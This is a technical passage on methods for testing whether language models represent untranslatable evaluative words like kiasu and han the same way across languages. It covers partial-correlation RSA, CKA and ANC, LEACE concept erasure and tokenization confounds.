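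A partial correlation removes this contribution. It requires a third table, V, that lists the difference in rated valence for each pair of words. If A and B are the tables for the two languages, the correlation left after valence is:

r(A,B | V) = [r(A,B) - r(A,V) r(B,V)] / √[(1 - r(A,V)²)(1 - r(B,V)²)]

The product r(A,V) r(B,V) is the correlation that valence would produce by itself. For example, suppose the two language tables correlate at 0.60 and each correlates at 0.70 with the valence table:

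(0.60 - 0.49) / (1 - 0.49) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

So most of the apparent agreement came from valence. The remaining 0.22 may still be too high, because noisy ratings remove too little of valence's effect. In the example with ten words of praise and ten of blame, a perfect valence table would reduce the correlation from 0.50 to 0. If the ratings table correlated at 0.80 with the true differences in valence, the formula would leave about 0.26, which a researcher might mistake for shared descriptive meaning.

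The same method can control for several tables at once. *Compositionality in the semantic network*, a study of word meaning in the brain, used partial correlations to control for a set of baseline tables. A test of gap words could control for separate valence tables from speakers of each language, as well as tables of differences in word frequency and token count.

Testing a partial correlation for significance takes an extra step, because shuffling the labels of one language table breaks its link with the valence table as well as with the other language. *Decoding individual identity from brain activity elicited in imagining common experiences* describes how to avoid this by predicting one table from the control table (here the valence table), shuffling only the residuals, and then adding the prediction back. The shuffle should still move whole words rather than single entries.

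### Anchor profiles for gap words

A gap word has no translation, so it can't have a row in both tables, but it does have a distance from every translatable word in its own language. A researcher can choose a set of close translation pairs as anchors and record the gap word's distance from the word in each pair that shares its language. These distances form the gap word's anchor profile. An English candidate, such as "greedy", has a profile of distances from the English words in the same pairs, so the two profiles can be compared.

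Here are invented profiles for *kiasu*, measured from Hokkien anchors, and for "greedy", measured from English ones:

| Anchor | Distance from *kiasu* | Distance from "greedy" |
|---|---|---|
| cruel | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| cowardly | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| lazy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| generous | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| brave | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| diligent | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The profiles of *kiasu* and "greedy" correlate at 0.75 only because both words are closer to the three negative anchors than to the three positive ones, so the correlation doesn't show that they are near-synonyms. If we subtract each word's average distance to the negative anchors from its individual distances to them, and do the same for the positive anchors, the correlation becomes -0.75. Among the negative anchors, *kiasu* is closest to "cowardly" and "greedy" is closest to "cruel".

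Six anchors are far too few for a real test. The anchors also have to cover descriptions that might distinguish the words. If none of them involved fear, the profiles might not show the main difference between *kiasu* and "greedy". As with probes, translatable words provide the baseline. If the profiles of "brave" and *valiente* correlate at only 0.40 after accounting for valence, a correlation of 0.35 between a gap word and its nearest equivalent isn't evidence of a gap in meaning.

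### Adding native speakers' judgments

Profiles describe how the model arranges words, which may differ from how people use them, so the profiles can be checked against the scenario judgments. The extension dissimilarity of two words can be defined as 1 minus the overlap between the sets of scenarios to which speakers apply them. Terms A and B from the invented scenario study have an overlap of 0.375, so their dissimilarity would be 0.625.

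A researcher can then correlate a table of these values for one language with the same language's hidden-state table, controlling for valence. A clear positive correlation would mean that the model's arrangement of the words reflects what they apply to as well as how positive they are. Because speakers of both languages judge the same scenarios, the researcher can also directly compute extension dissimilarities between *kiasu* and English words.

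If hypothesis 1 is true, ordinary translation pairs should have similar profiles both before and after controlling for valence. A gap word and its nearest equivalent should both be closer to anchors of their own valence, but the rest of their profiles should match less well than those of translation pairs. The mismatch should also fit the speakers' judgments. If Singaporeans apply *kiasu* mainly where someone fears missing out, *kiasu* should be closer than "greedy" to words about fear. A mismatch unrelated to the judgments would more likely mean that the model hasn't learned the word well.

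Hypothesis 2 predicts that the profiles match about as well as those of translation pairs. If they do, the speakers' judgments can show whether the words are near-equivalents or the model represents the gap word too much like a familiar one.

### English and Korean speakers, and two models

Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 57 emotion concepts in English and Korean. The concepts came from earlier research in English. Twenty-five translators independently put them into Korean, agreeing about 67% of the time on average, and four bilingual experts settled the final list. Then 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers rated the similarity of pairs of concepts from 0 to 100 in their native language. Each participant rated only some of the 1,596 pairs, and each pair received roughly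 15 ratings per language.

The English and Korean tables had a rank correlation of 0.72. Positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters in both languages, so valence must account for part of the agreement. Kwon and colleagues correlated the full tables without controlling for valence, so it is unclear how much the tables would agree apart from it. They describe 48% of the variance as unshared (1 - 0.72²), but some of that is likely to be noise because each pair received few ratings.

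Some differences were specific to particular emotions, though. English speakers rated guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did, while Korean speakers saw more similarity than English speakers in some pairs with opposite valence, such as happiness and regret. "Unhappiness" was close to many other emotions in both languages, but its nearest neighbors were active emotions such as anger and exasperation in Korean, and despair, hopelessness and devastation in English. An anchor profile can detect this kind of difference between words that have the same valence.

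Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 for the same ratings, ten times per pair. The correlations with people's ratings were:

| Model and prompt language | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Both models matched English speakers better than Korean speakers even when the prompt was in Korean, perhaps because English dominates their training data. But when the partial correlation formula is used to control for the English speakers' ratings, GPT-4o's correlation with Korean speakers rises from about 0.19 with English prompts to 0.35 with Korean ones, and Claude 3.5's rises from about 0.20 to 0.41. The models had therefore learned something specific to Korean.

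Noise could explain some of the gap between the columns, because noisier Korean ratings would lower every correlation with Korean speakers. When each participant has a full table, Nili and colleagues suggest estimating the noise ceiling by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's. Here each person rated only some of the pairs, so the ceiling would have to be estimated from split halves instead.

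The study has two other limitations for testing gap words. It measured the two models' answers rather than their hidden states, and newer models have since replaced both. It also started from English concepts, so it couldn't include Korean gap words such as *han*. Kwon and colleagues plan to add concepts found only in Korean. They also suggest that several concepts in one language may together capture a concept in the other better than any single translation.

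### Low agreement for basic words in 81 languages

Hidden states can give much lower figures. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared 196 basic concepts, such as body parts, colors and numbers, across 81 languages in two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. The average correlation between two languages' tables was about 0.09 in mBERT and 0.07 in XLM-R. Even so, agreement within each group of concepts was higher than in any of 2,000 shuffles of the labels.

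This may be partly because Wang and colleagues gave the models isolated words and used the last layer, where other studies find that representations of different languages become less similar again. The contrast with 0.72 for people therefore doesn't mean that these models lack meanings shared across languages.

Agreement was higher for a "socio-cultural" group of concepts than for nature and motion (0.13 versus 0.08 in mBERT). The socio-cultural group includes evaluative words, but it also includes words for colors, times, tools and numbers, so this is weak evidence about evaluation in particular.

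### Models that never saw the other language

When one model learns many languages, the languages share its parameters and often some of its tokens, and the training text may contain translations or explanations of foreign words. Any of these could make the languages' hidden states more similar. Models trained separately on single languages share none of this, so agreement between them has to come from the languages themselves and the world that people describe in them.

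Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared three versions of the language model BERT, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. They gave the models *The Little Prince* in the three languages, divided into 1,649 matching sentences, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence. Because the models don't share coordinates, the researchers used half of the sentences to learn a rotation from one model to another. For the other half, they correlated the first model's rotated hidden states with the second model's own.

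The average correlation was 0.115, relative to a baseline from untrained models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, and English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese. The 0.115 average isn't comparable with the 0.72 for English and Korean speakers, because it measures how well individual numbers match after a rotation, while RSA compares tables of distances. The rotation was learned in 768 dimensions from only about 825 sentences, so the true agreement could be higher. But the sentences came from a single children's book whose professional translators had tried to preserve its meaning, which probably made the languages look more alike.

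*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compares small models for nine languages, each trained on a single language, with English making up at most 0.1% of the other languages' training text. The similarity measure is CKA, a relative of RSA that runs from 0 to 1. CKA averaged 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 for the same sentences paired at random. Similarity grew with the amount of training text and was higher for related languages. For individual words within the sentences, CKA was 0.38 when the words were matched and 0.03 when they were paired at random.

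The shared arrangement also carried information that another model could use. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues took the English model's hidden state for a country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model's hidden states for a sentence about a different country's capital. This raised the probability that the German model would answer with the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases. Hidden states from the German model itself raised it in 98% of cases, and random ones in about half.

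Training a separate model on each language would be especially useful for gap words. In a multilingual model, *han* might be close to English "resentment" partly because the training data included English explanations of *han*. A Korean-only model's training data contains few if any of these. A researcher could compare the anchor profile of *han* in a Korean model with that of "resentment" in an English model without learning a rotation between the two models.

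### CKA and the objection to using it across languages

CKA stands for centered kernel alignment. After subtracting the average hidden state in each language, a researcher computes the dot product of every two sentences, which gives a table K for one language and a table L for the other. The simplest version, linear CKA, is the cosine similarity between these tables:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

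Unlike RSA with rank correlations, CKA depends on the size of the entries, so a few directions with a lot of variation can dominate it. Suppose two languages match exactly along 20 directions, but each also has one direction, unrelated to the other's, with ten times the standard deviation. CKA would be 20/10,020, or about 0.002.

Two studies disagreed about whether mBERT's representations of different languages grow more or less similar in deeper layers. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the disagreement to a particular combination of similarity measure and method of summarizing a sentence. They recommended averaging over all the tokens in a sentence and using CKA or a similar measure.

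A year later, in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) found a case in which CKA itself failed. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text, differing only in where and how they rescale numbers inside each layer. After further training on a reasoning task in English, all three did about equally well on it in French and Bulgarian, with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.72. But in one version, CKA between languages fell to almost zero in the second half of the layers, even though translations were still clearly similar there. In those layers, out of 10,000 candidates, the French sentence closest to an English one was its translation more than half of the time.

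Their alternative is average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). For each of the n numbers in a hidden state, it correlates the values for sentences in one language (x_i) with the values for their translations (y_i), then averages the results without their signs:

ANC = (1/n) Σ |corr(x_i, y_i)|

In the version of XLM-R where CKA failed, ANC still showed similarity in the deeper layers. ANC only works within one model, because the 57th number in one model doesn't correspond to the 57th number in another. Del and Fishel still consider measures like CKA the best fit for separately trained models, so their objection doesn't count against Zhou and colleagues' use of CKA.

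Researchers have since used both measures and proposed others. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ANC and finds stronger correlations when both languages have plenty of training data than when either has little. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) reports that another measure based on individual neurons predicts multilingual performance better than either CKA or ANC. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) includes CKA among five measures to test it on African languages.

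Two recent studies seem to have conflicting results on CKA. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) fine-tuned 21 models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. The models' performance had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with CKA, compared with 0.84 with ANC and 0.90 with interlingual local overlap, which measures how often a token's nearest neighbors come from other languages. Interlingual local overlap was also the only measure that predicted differences between models of the same family. The researchers attribute the disagreement between measures to hidden states lying in a narrow cone, often with most of their variation in a few directions.

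By contrast, *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) found that a language's CKA similarity to English was the strongest predictor of how accurately seven models handled it. When similarity was one standard deviation higher, accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher on tests of understanding and 9.4 points higher on tests of reasoning. The two results are compatible, because *DEPART* compared more than 60 languages, many with little training data, while Holmström and colleagues compared models on ten well-covered languages. CKA may distinguish well-learned languages from poorly learned ones even if it doesn't rank models correctly.

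CKA and ANC each give a whole set of items one score that mixes valence with description, so neither can replace partial RSA in a test of gap words. But ANC depends on the model's coordinates, so it would be a useful addition within a single multilingual model. If two languages' evaluative words had a high RSA correlation but a low ANC, the model might be arranging them in the same way along different directions, as hypothesis 3 predicts for valence.

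## Removing valence or language information as a control

A translation-pair probe may have learned something that only correlates with valence, and two similarity tables may agree only because both separate praise from blame. Concept erasure can test for both problems. It alters the hidden states so that a probe can no longer recover a chosen property from them, and the researcher then repeats the measurement. If the result holds, it didn't depend on the erased information, at least in the form that the method removes.

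### How LEACE works

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proposed a method that blocks every linear probe for a property with the least possible change to the hidden states. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. It replaces each hidden state x with

r(x) = x - W⁺ P W (x - μ)

- μ is the average hidden state of the words used to fit the eraser.
- W is a "whitening" matrix, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. It equals (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for any matrix. W⁺ undoes the whitening.
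- P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions W Σ_XZ. Here Z is the property to erase, such as a valence rating or a language label, and Σ_XZ is the covariance between each number in the hidden state and Z.

The formula subtracts the average, whitens the result, keeps only the part that varies with Z, undoes the whitening, and takes that part away from the original hidden state. If Z is a single number per word, such as a valence rating, the formula reduces to

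r(x) = x - c [b · (x - μ)] / (b · c)

where c is Σ_XZ and b contains the weights of an ordinary regression of the ratings on the hidden states. LEACE therefore uses the regression weights to estimate how much valence a word has, and subtracts that amount along c. If the ratings only divide the words into positive and negative, c points along the difference of means.

LEACE gives positive and negative words the same average hidden state. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. They show that, on average, a linear classifier does no better on the actual words than it would if each word were replaced by its class average. When the class averages are identical, this replacement makes every word the same, so the classifier can only make a constant guess. For continuous ratings, the guarantee covers only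 least-squares regression.

### Erasing valence can also erase description

LEACE removes everything that linearly predicts valence, which may include part of a word's description. Let a be a word's valence and d its harmfulness, scored so that a higher number means less harm. Both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, because most words for harmful conduct are negative. Suppose the hidden state is simply (a, d). Then c is (1, 0.8), b is (1, 0), and the result is

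(a, d) - (1, 0.8) a = (0, d - 0.8a)

The variance of d - 0.8a is 1 + 0.64 - 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so erasing valence removes 64% of the variance in harmfulness, even though the model stored harmfulness in a separate number.

A gentler method would set the first number to 0 and leave the second unchanged, but a probe could then still predict valence from harmfulness with a correlation of 0.8. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a similar example about verbs, where knowing the verb largely reveals whether it is singular or plural. A projection could remove all information about grammatical number only by deleting the verb's identity too. The paper therefore rejects "no information left" as the definition of successful erasure.

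Overlapping directions can cause a similar loss, even when the two properties are uncorrelated. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) point out that if two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, removing one by orthogonal projection leaves 1 - ρ² of the other's squared length. When ρ is 0.8, that is again 0.36. LEACE can often avoid this loss by projecting obliquely, but not when both properties lie along the same line. In 30 small networks that represented two features in opposite directions, removing one feature with LEACE raised the error on the other from 0.020 to 0.044.

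*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a variant called SPLICE, which erases one property while preserving the hidden states' covariance with another. In the example, SPLICE would multiply d - 0.8a by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, which restores the covariance with harmfulness but leaves the correlation at 0.6. The paper also proves that a linear probe refitted without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either method. SPLICE can't bring back the lost information, but it can help when a later part of the model has to use the edited hidden states without retraining.

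A word list in which valence and description are less correlated can prevent the eraser from removing descriptive information along with valence. The share of descriptive variance lost is the square of the correlation, so it falls from 64% at a correlation of 0.8 to 25% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.2. Including pairs with similar descriptions and opposite valence, such as "thrifty" and "stingy", lowers the correlation. For a word with no positive counterpart, such as "cruel", a researcher could fit the eraser on matched words and then apply it to that word. If valence and harmfulness were uncorrelated in the matched list, the eraser would remove the valence component and leave the harmfulness component untouched. A new probe fitted on unmatched words could then still predict valence from harmfulness. That is acceptable when comparing descriptions, but not when testing whether valence is gone.

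Matched words also matter for hypothesis 4, which holds that valence and description interact. With an unbalanced word list, erasing valence can damage descriptive similarities even when the two are completely separate. This happened in the example above, where the imbalance caused the whole loss, so such damage alone does not show that the model fuses valence and description.

With matched words, erasure provides a sharper test of hypothesis 4. Suppose that for words about money, praise is (1, 0) and blame is (-1, 0), while for words about danger, praise is (0, 1) and blame is (0, -1). With equal numbers of each, LEACE produces:

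| | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Money | (0.5, -0.5) | (-0.5, 0.5) |
| Danger | (-0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, -0.5) |

Praise and blame now both average (0, 0), so no linear probe fitted on the full list can separate them. But a probe fitted only on the money words still separates praise from blame perfectly, and so does one fitted only on the danger words. Both probes would fail if the two subjects shared one valence direction, so researchers should refit a probe within each subject after erasing valence from the full list.

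### Three erasure controls and their predictions

Erasing language identity tests whether valence transfer depends on a direction that distinguishes the languages. The researcher fits LEACE with language labels on English words and their Spanish translations, then repeats the translation-pair probe. That probe already subtracts each language's average, but LEACE also removes variation within each language along the direction between the averages. Transfer should survive this under hypothesis 1, while under hypothesis 3 it should be poor both before and after, because removing this direction doesn't make two different valence directions the same.

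Gap words should be left out of the list used to fit this eraser. If only the Hokkien words in the list involve a fear of missing out, that feature will be correlated with the language label, and LEACE will remove part of it along with language identity. *Kiasu* would then look more like an ordinary word for greed than it did in the original hidden states. Translation pairs avoid most of this problem because the two words in each pair have roughly the same meaning.

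Erasing valence tests whether similarities between words depend on more than praise and blame. The researcher erases valence from both languages, then recomputes the similarity tables and anchor profiles. If the original tables reflected descriptive meaning, ordinary translation pairs should still match. As with partial correlations, gap words and their nearest equivalents should match less well than these pairs under hypothesis 1 and about as well under hypothesis 2. If the translation pairs stop matching, either the original agreement came mostly from valence or the eraser removed too much.

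Erasing signed valence ratings with LEACE leaves the strength of evaluation in place, because strength is uncorrelated with valence in a balanced list. "Cruel" and "generous" have opposite valence but are both strongly evaluative, while "wooden" is not. Two languages could then have similar tables because strongly evaluative words are separated from neutral ones in both. Since Z can contain several numbers per word, a researcher can erase the rating and its absolute value together.

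Cross-language erasure is the most direct test of a shared valence direction. The researcher fits LEACE on English words and their ratings, applies it to Spanish hidden states after subtracting the Spanish average, and fits a new probe on the edited Spanish states. The new probe should predict ratings for held-out Spanish words poorly if the languages share the direction, but almost as well as before under hypothesis 3. Refitting is essential, since the old Spanish probe might fail only because the editing shifted the hidden states.

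This test also works when the hidden state stores valence redundantly. If two numbers in the hidden state both equal valence, an English probe could use only the first and a Spanish probe only the second, so the probes would have a cosine of 0 even though the languages share valence. The covariance c is (1, 1) in both languages, so erasing valence in English also removes it in Spanish.

Erasure results are harder to interpret when two languages only partly share a valence direction. Suppose valence runs along (1, 0) in English and (0.8, 0.6) in Spanish, so the cosine is 0.8. Erasing the English direction removes the first coordinate and leaves 0.6 times the valence in the second. Without noise, a refitted Spanish probe would still predict valence perfectly. If each coordinate also contains independent noise with the same variance as valence, the best probe's correlation with valence falls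 from 0.71 to 0.51. A Spanish probe can therefore still predict valence after the English direction is erased, even when the cosine between the two directions is high.

Interpreting the effect of erasing the English valence direction requires a baseline from within Spanish. Suppose the correlation between predicted and rated valence for held-out Spanish words is 0.72 before erasure, 0.31 after erasing the English direction, and 0.25 after instead erasing a direction estimated from other Spanish words. Erasing the English direction then lowers the correlation almost as much as erasing the Spanish one, as hypothesis 1 predicts. Estimation error can explain why neither lowers it to 0. If erasing the English direction had lowered the correlation only to 0.68, the result would favor hypothesis 3.

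The English and Spanish lists should still contain different concepts, so that the refitted probe doesn't fail merely because both lists link valence to the same descriptive feature. About 20 gap words are too few to refit a probe on, so the researcher can instead refit it on ordinary Spanish words and check whether its predictions worsen as much for the gap words as for new ordinary words.

### Checking the eraser itself

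Almost any change to hidden states can make a model's performance worse, so each control needs a comparison that removes the same number of random directions. Belrose and colleagues made this comparison when they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. Before erasure, LLaMA 7B's prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte. Removing random directions left it at 0.69, while erasing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the extra increase to damage to other useful information. If they had used only the older method, they would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

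Random removal is a weak control when valence is a single rating. LEACE then deletes only one direction, and a random direction in a 4,000-dimensional space contains 1/4,000 of the variance on average. Researchers could add a stronger control by fitting LEACE to ratings shuffled among the words, or by erasing an unrelated property such as how concrete a word's meaning is.

Testing on held-out words is just as important, because the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. With 4,000 numbers per hidden state, the covariance matrix has about 8 million distinct entries, far more than a list of 200 words can determine. An eraser fitted on so few words will partly remove chance patterns in that list and leave valence in new words. Belrose and colleagues fitted their erasers on about 4 million tokens for the experiment on parts of speech. A researcher with a short word list could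 first compress the hidden states to a few dozen numbers. The researcher should also split the list by concept, as with probes.

Finally, the researcher should check that unrelated meaning remains. After erasing valence, "book" should still be close to its Spanish translation, and a probe should still distinguish words about money from words about danger. Belrose and colleagues made a similar check after erasing gender from a model's representations of short biographies. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, although gender and profession are related in that data.

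### What happens when researchers remove language information

The working equation assumes that each language adds the same vector, m_L, to all its words. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested this assumption in NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta. The data were 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. Mathewson divided the variation among the hidden states into a part due to the concept, a part due to a constant shift for each language, and a remainder:

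| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

For words presented alone, the average distance between concepts was only 1.15 times the average distance between translations of the same concept. Subtracting each language's average raised this ratio to 2.46, compared with about 1.01 when Mathewson shuffled the concept labels. The improvement was similar for languages with different writing systems, so shared spelling doesn't explain it. The language shifts also occupied far fewer dimensions than the concepts, which makes it more plausible that an eraser can remove language identity without destroying much meaning.

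A constant shift therefore accounts for much of the difference between languages in this model. But almost a third of the variation is left over, and this would include any way a concept's representation depends on the language, such as a difference in valence direction. NLLB-200 also learned to translate, which may make its representations more alike across languages than those of a general language model. And because English context words shrank the language share from 25.7% to 3.8%, putting Spanish or Korean test words in an English sentence could make the languages look more similar than they do in native sentences.

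Removing language identity doesn't necessarily improve performance. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied two models that match images with captions. Both were much worse in languages such as Swahili than in English. A linear classifier could identify a caption's language from its final representation at least 99% of the time, so language information might have been interfering with the matching. Removing it with LEACE reduced the classifier to chance but changed the share of images matched with the right caption by at most 1.5 percentage points, about the same effect as removing 12 random directions.

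Han and colleagues replaced a Swahili caption's hidden state, three layers from the end of the text encoder, with the one for its English equivalent, and accuracy in one of the models rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using a random English caption's hidden state instead lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the caption's content rather than its language. A valence probe could likewise fail because the model has represented a Swahili word poorly, and removing the language direction won't supply the missing meaning.

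Erasure can make a large difference in other tasks. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) searched a mixed collection of Swiss court summaries for the German or Italian version of a given summary. With one embedding model, erasing language identity raised the rate of correct first results from 17.5% to 82.6%. Gains were smaller in bitext mining, the task of finding a sentence's translation in a large collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by less than 0.01 in 15 of 28 tasks, the largest gain was 0.217, and no score fell by more than 0.01.

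Task design probably explains much of the contrast. In the Swiss collection, the possible matches for a German summary included other German summaries as well as Italian ones, so a shift between languages could easily push the translation down the list. Han and colleagues compared images with captions separately for each language, and a shift that affects all the captions alike has little influence on which one fits best. A nearest-neighbor search for gap words resembles the Swiss task if the candidates come from both languages, but erasing language identity may matter much less if they are all English.

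Fan and colleagues also applied their erasers to unrelated benchmarks and found no general loss of quality. But they note that an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results with LEACE.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, used LEACE to split hidden states into the part it removes and the part it keeps. They fitted it on 2,560 parallel sentences in each of 12 languages and tested it on new sentences in three language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removed parts of sentences in the same language were almost identical, whatever their content. In the kept parts, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to other sentences in its own language, as it should be once language identity is erased.

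The separation was less complete for six languages that Yamamoto and colleagues had not used to fit the eraser. Sentences in these languages still formed loose clusters by language in the kept part. A test of *han* or *kiasu* should therefore include ordinary translated words from Korean or Hokkien when fitting the language eraser. These four studies support using language erasure as a control, but they didn't erase valence, so they don't show whether languages share a valence direction.

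### What a linear eraser can leave behind

A linear probe can fail to detect information that other methods recover easily. If half the positive words lie at -1 on a line, half lie at 1, and all the negative words lie at 0, both groups have the same average. No linear classifier can separate them, but a rule that labels words close to 0 as negative separates them perfectly.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, show how much can remain in practice. They applied LEACE to three sets of text representations and trained small neural networks to recover the erased property:

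| Data and property | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings: male or female association | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Biographies: gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Tweets: African-American or Standard American English | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

The networks lost very little accuracy. Information about valence could easily remain in a similar way, since Lyngbaek and colleagues found that neutral sentences lie to one side of the line from negative to positive. If a linear Spanish probe fails after cross-language erasure but a small neural network succeeds, the two languages share a linear valence direction, and the model still has other information about Spanish valence.

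Stronger methods remove more of these traces but also more of the other information. When Saillenfest and Lemberger applied their own method after LEACE, accuracy at predicting gender from the biographies fell to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. With LEACE alone, occupation accuracy was 79.8%. In a study of thick terms, such a loss could destroy the descriptive content that the researcher wanted to compare. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method also works only with distinct categories, so the researcher would have to divide valence into a few classes instead of using a continuous scale.

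A model can also stop reporting information that it still encodes. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 small networks to stop reporting one feature of their input without changing how the networks encoded it. Afterward, the output for that feature distinguished inputs with and without it no better than chance (an AUC of 0.505). Restoring one number in each network, the threshold a signal must exceed to produce any output, raised the AUC to 0.815.

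To find out whether the model had been using the erased information, the researcher has to let it continue from the edited hidden states and see whether its answers change, because successful erasure alone doesn't prove this. Belrose and colleagues ran this test on parts of speech in BERT, one layer at a time. Erasure reduced performance most in layer 11, although earlier research had found that linear probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers. Valence may therefore matter most in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to detect.

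Editing one layer can also understate the model's reliance on a property, because later layers may rebuild it from surrounding words. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues fit and apply an eraser at each layer in turn, starting from the first. For *kiasu*, a researcher could erase the English valence direction at every layer, then ask the model whether a speaker who uses the word is praising or criticizing someone. If this made the model's answers much less accurate than removing a random direction did, but the model could still pick out the incidents the word applies to, that would be good evidence that it had been using a valence direction shared with English.

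## How tokenization and unequal training data can mislead the tests

A model is likely to learn a gap word less well than its nearest equivalent, because gap words tend to be rarer and to take more tokens. "Greedy" appears in far more text than *kiasu*, and a tokenizer that keeps "greedy" whole may split *kiasu* into "k", "ias" and "u". Poor learning of *kiasu* can then look like a gap in meaning. A model trained mostly on English is also more likely to treat *kiasu* as little more than a foreign spelling of "greedy", which can look like shared valence.

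### How rarity imitates a difference in meaning

Suppose that *kiasu* and "greedy" meant the same thing, and that their anchor profiles would correlate at 0.80 if the model had seen both words equally often. Because *kiasu* is rare, its distances from the anchors contain random errors. If these errors vary as much as the true distances do, the correlation falls to 0.80/√2, or about 0.57. Ordinary translation pairs would still correlate at about 0.80, so *kiasu* would seem to have no match in English.

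Rarity may impair a model's learning of a word's valence much less than its learning of the word's description. A few sentences are often enough to show that a word is an insult, but not which acts it covers. A valence probe could therefore classify a poorly learned gap word correctly even though the word matches no English word in description, which is the result that hypothesis 1 predicts. Screening out words that the model doesn't understand removes the worst cases, but the remaining words will still vary in how well the model has learned them.

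### Fertility differs by language and by model

Fertility is the average number of tokens into which a tokenizer splits a word, or the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, counted tokens for a list of about 70 mostly everyday words, such as "cat" and "money", and their translations. The averages were:

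| Model | English | French | German | Dutch | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.39 | 2.03 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1.31 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Aya-23-35B | 1.31 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.47 |

English has the lowest fertility (tokens per word) in all four models, but the ranking of the other languages varies by model. Mixtral's tokenizer split every Mandarin word, while Gemma's kept most of them whole. A Mandarin gap word could therefore look different from its English equivalent in one model and similar to it in another, only because the tokenizers differ.

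Models often perform worse in languages with high fertility. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. The trend was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

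But tokenizers learn to keep common strings whole, so a language with little training data usually has high fertility too. Lundin and colleagues point out that their results can't separate the effects of fertility and scarce training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues studied more than 60 languages and included both fertility and the resources available for each language in one analysis. They found that similarity to English predicted accuracy, while the average effect of fertility across their seven models was not clearly different from zero. On reasoning tests, though, the effect in individual models varied by about 6 percentage points on either side of that average. A tokenizer may therefore affect results in the model under study even if it makes little difference in most others.

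### Where to read a word that has several tokens

In most current language models, a hidden state depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The hidden state at the first token of *kiasu* therefore contains no information about the rest of the word. Averaging over the word's tokens mixes this early state with later ones that reflect more of the word.

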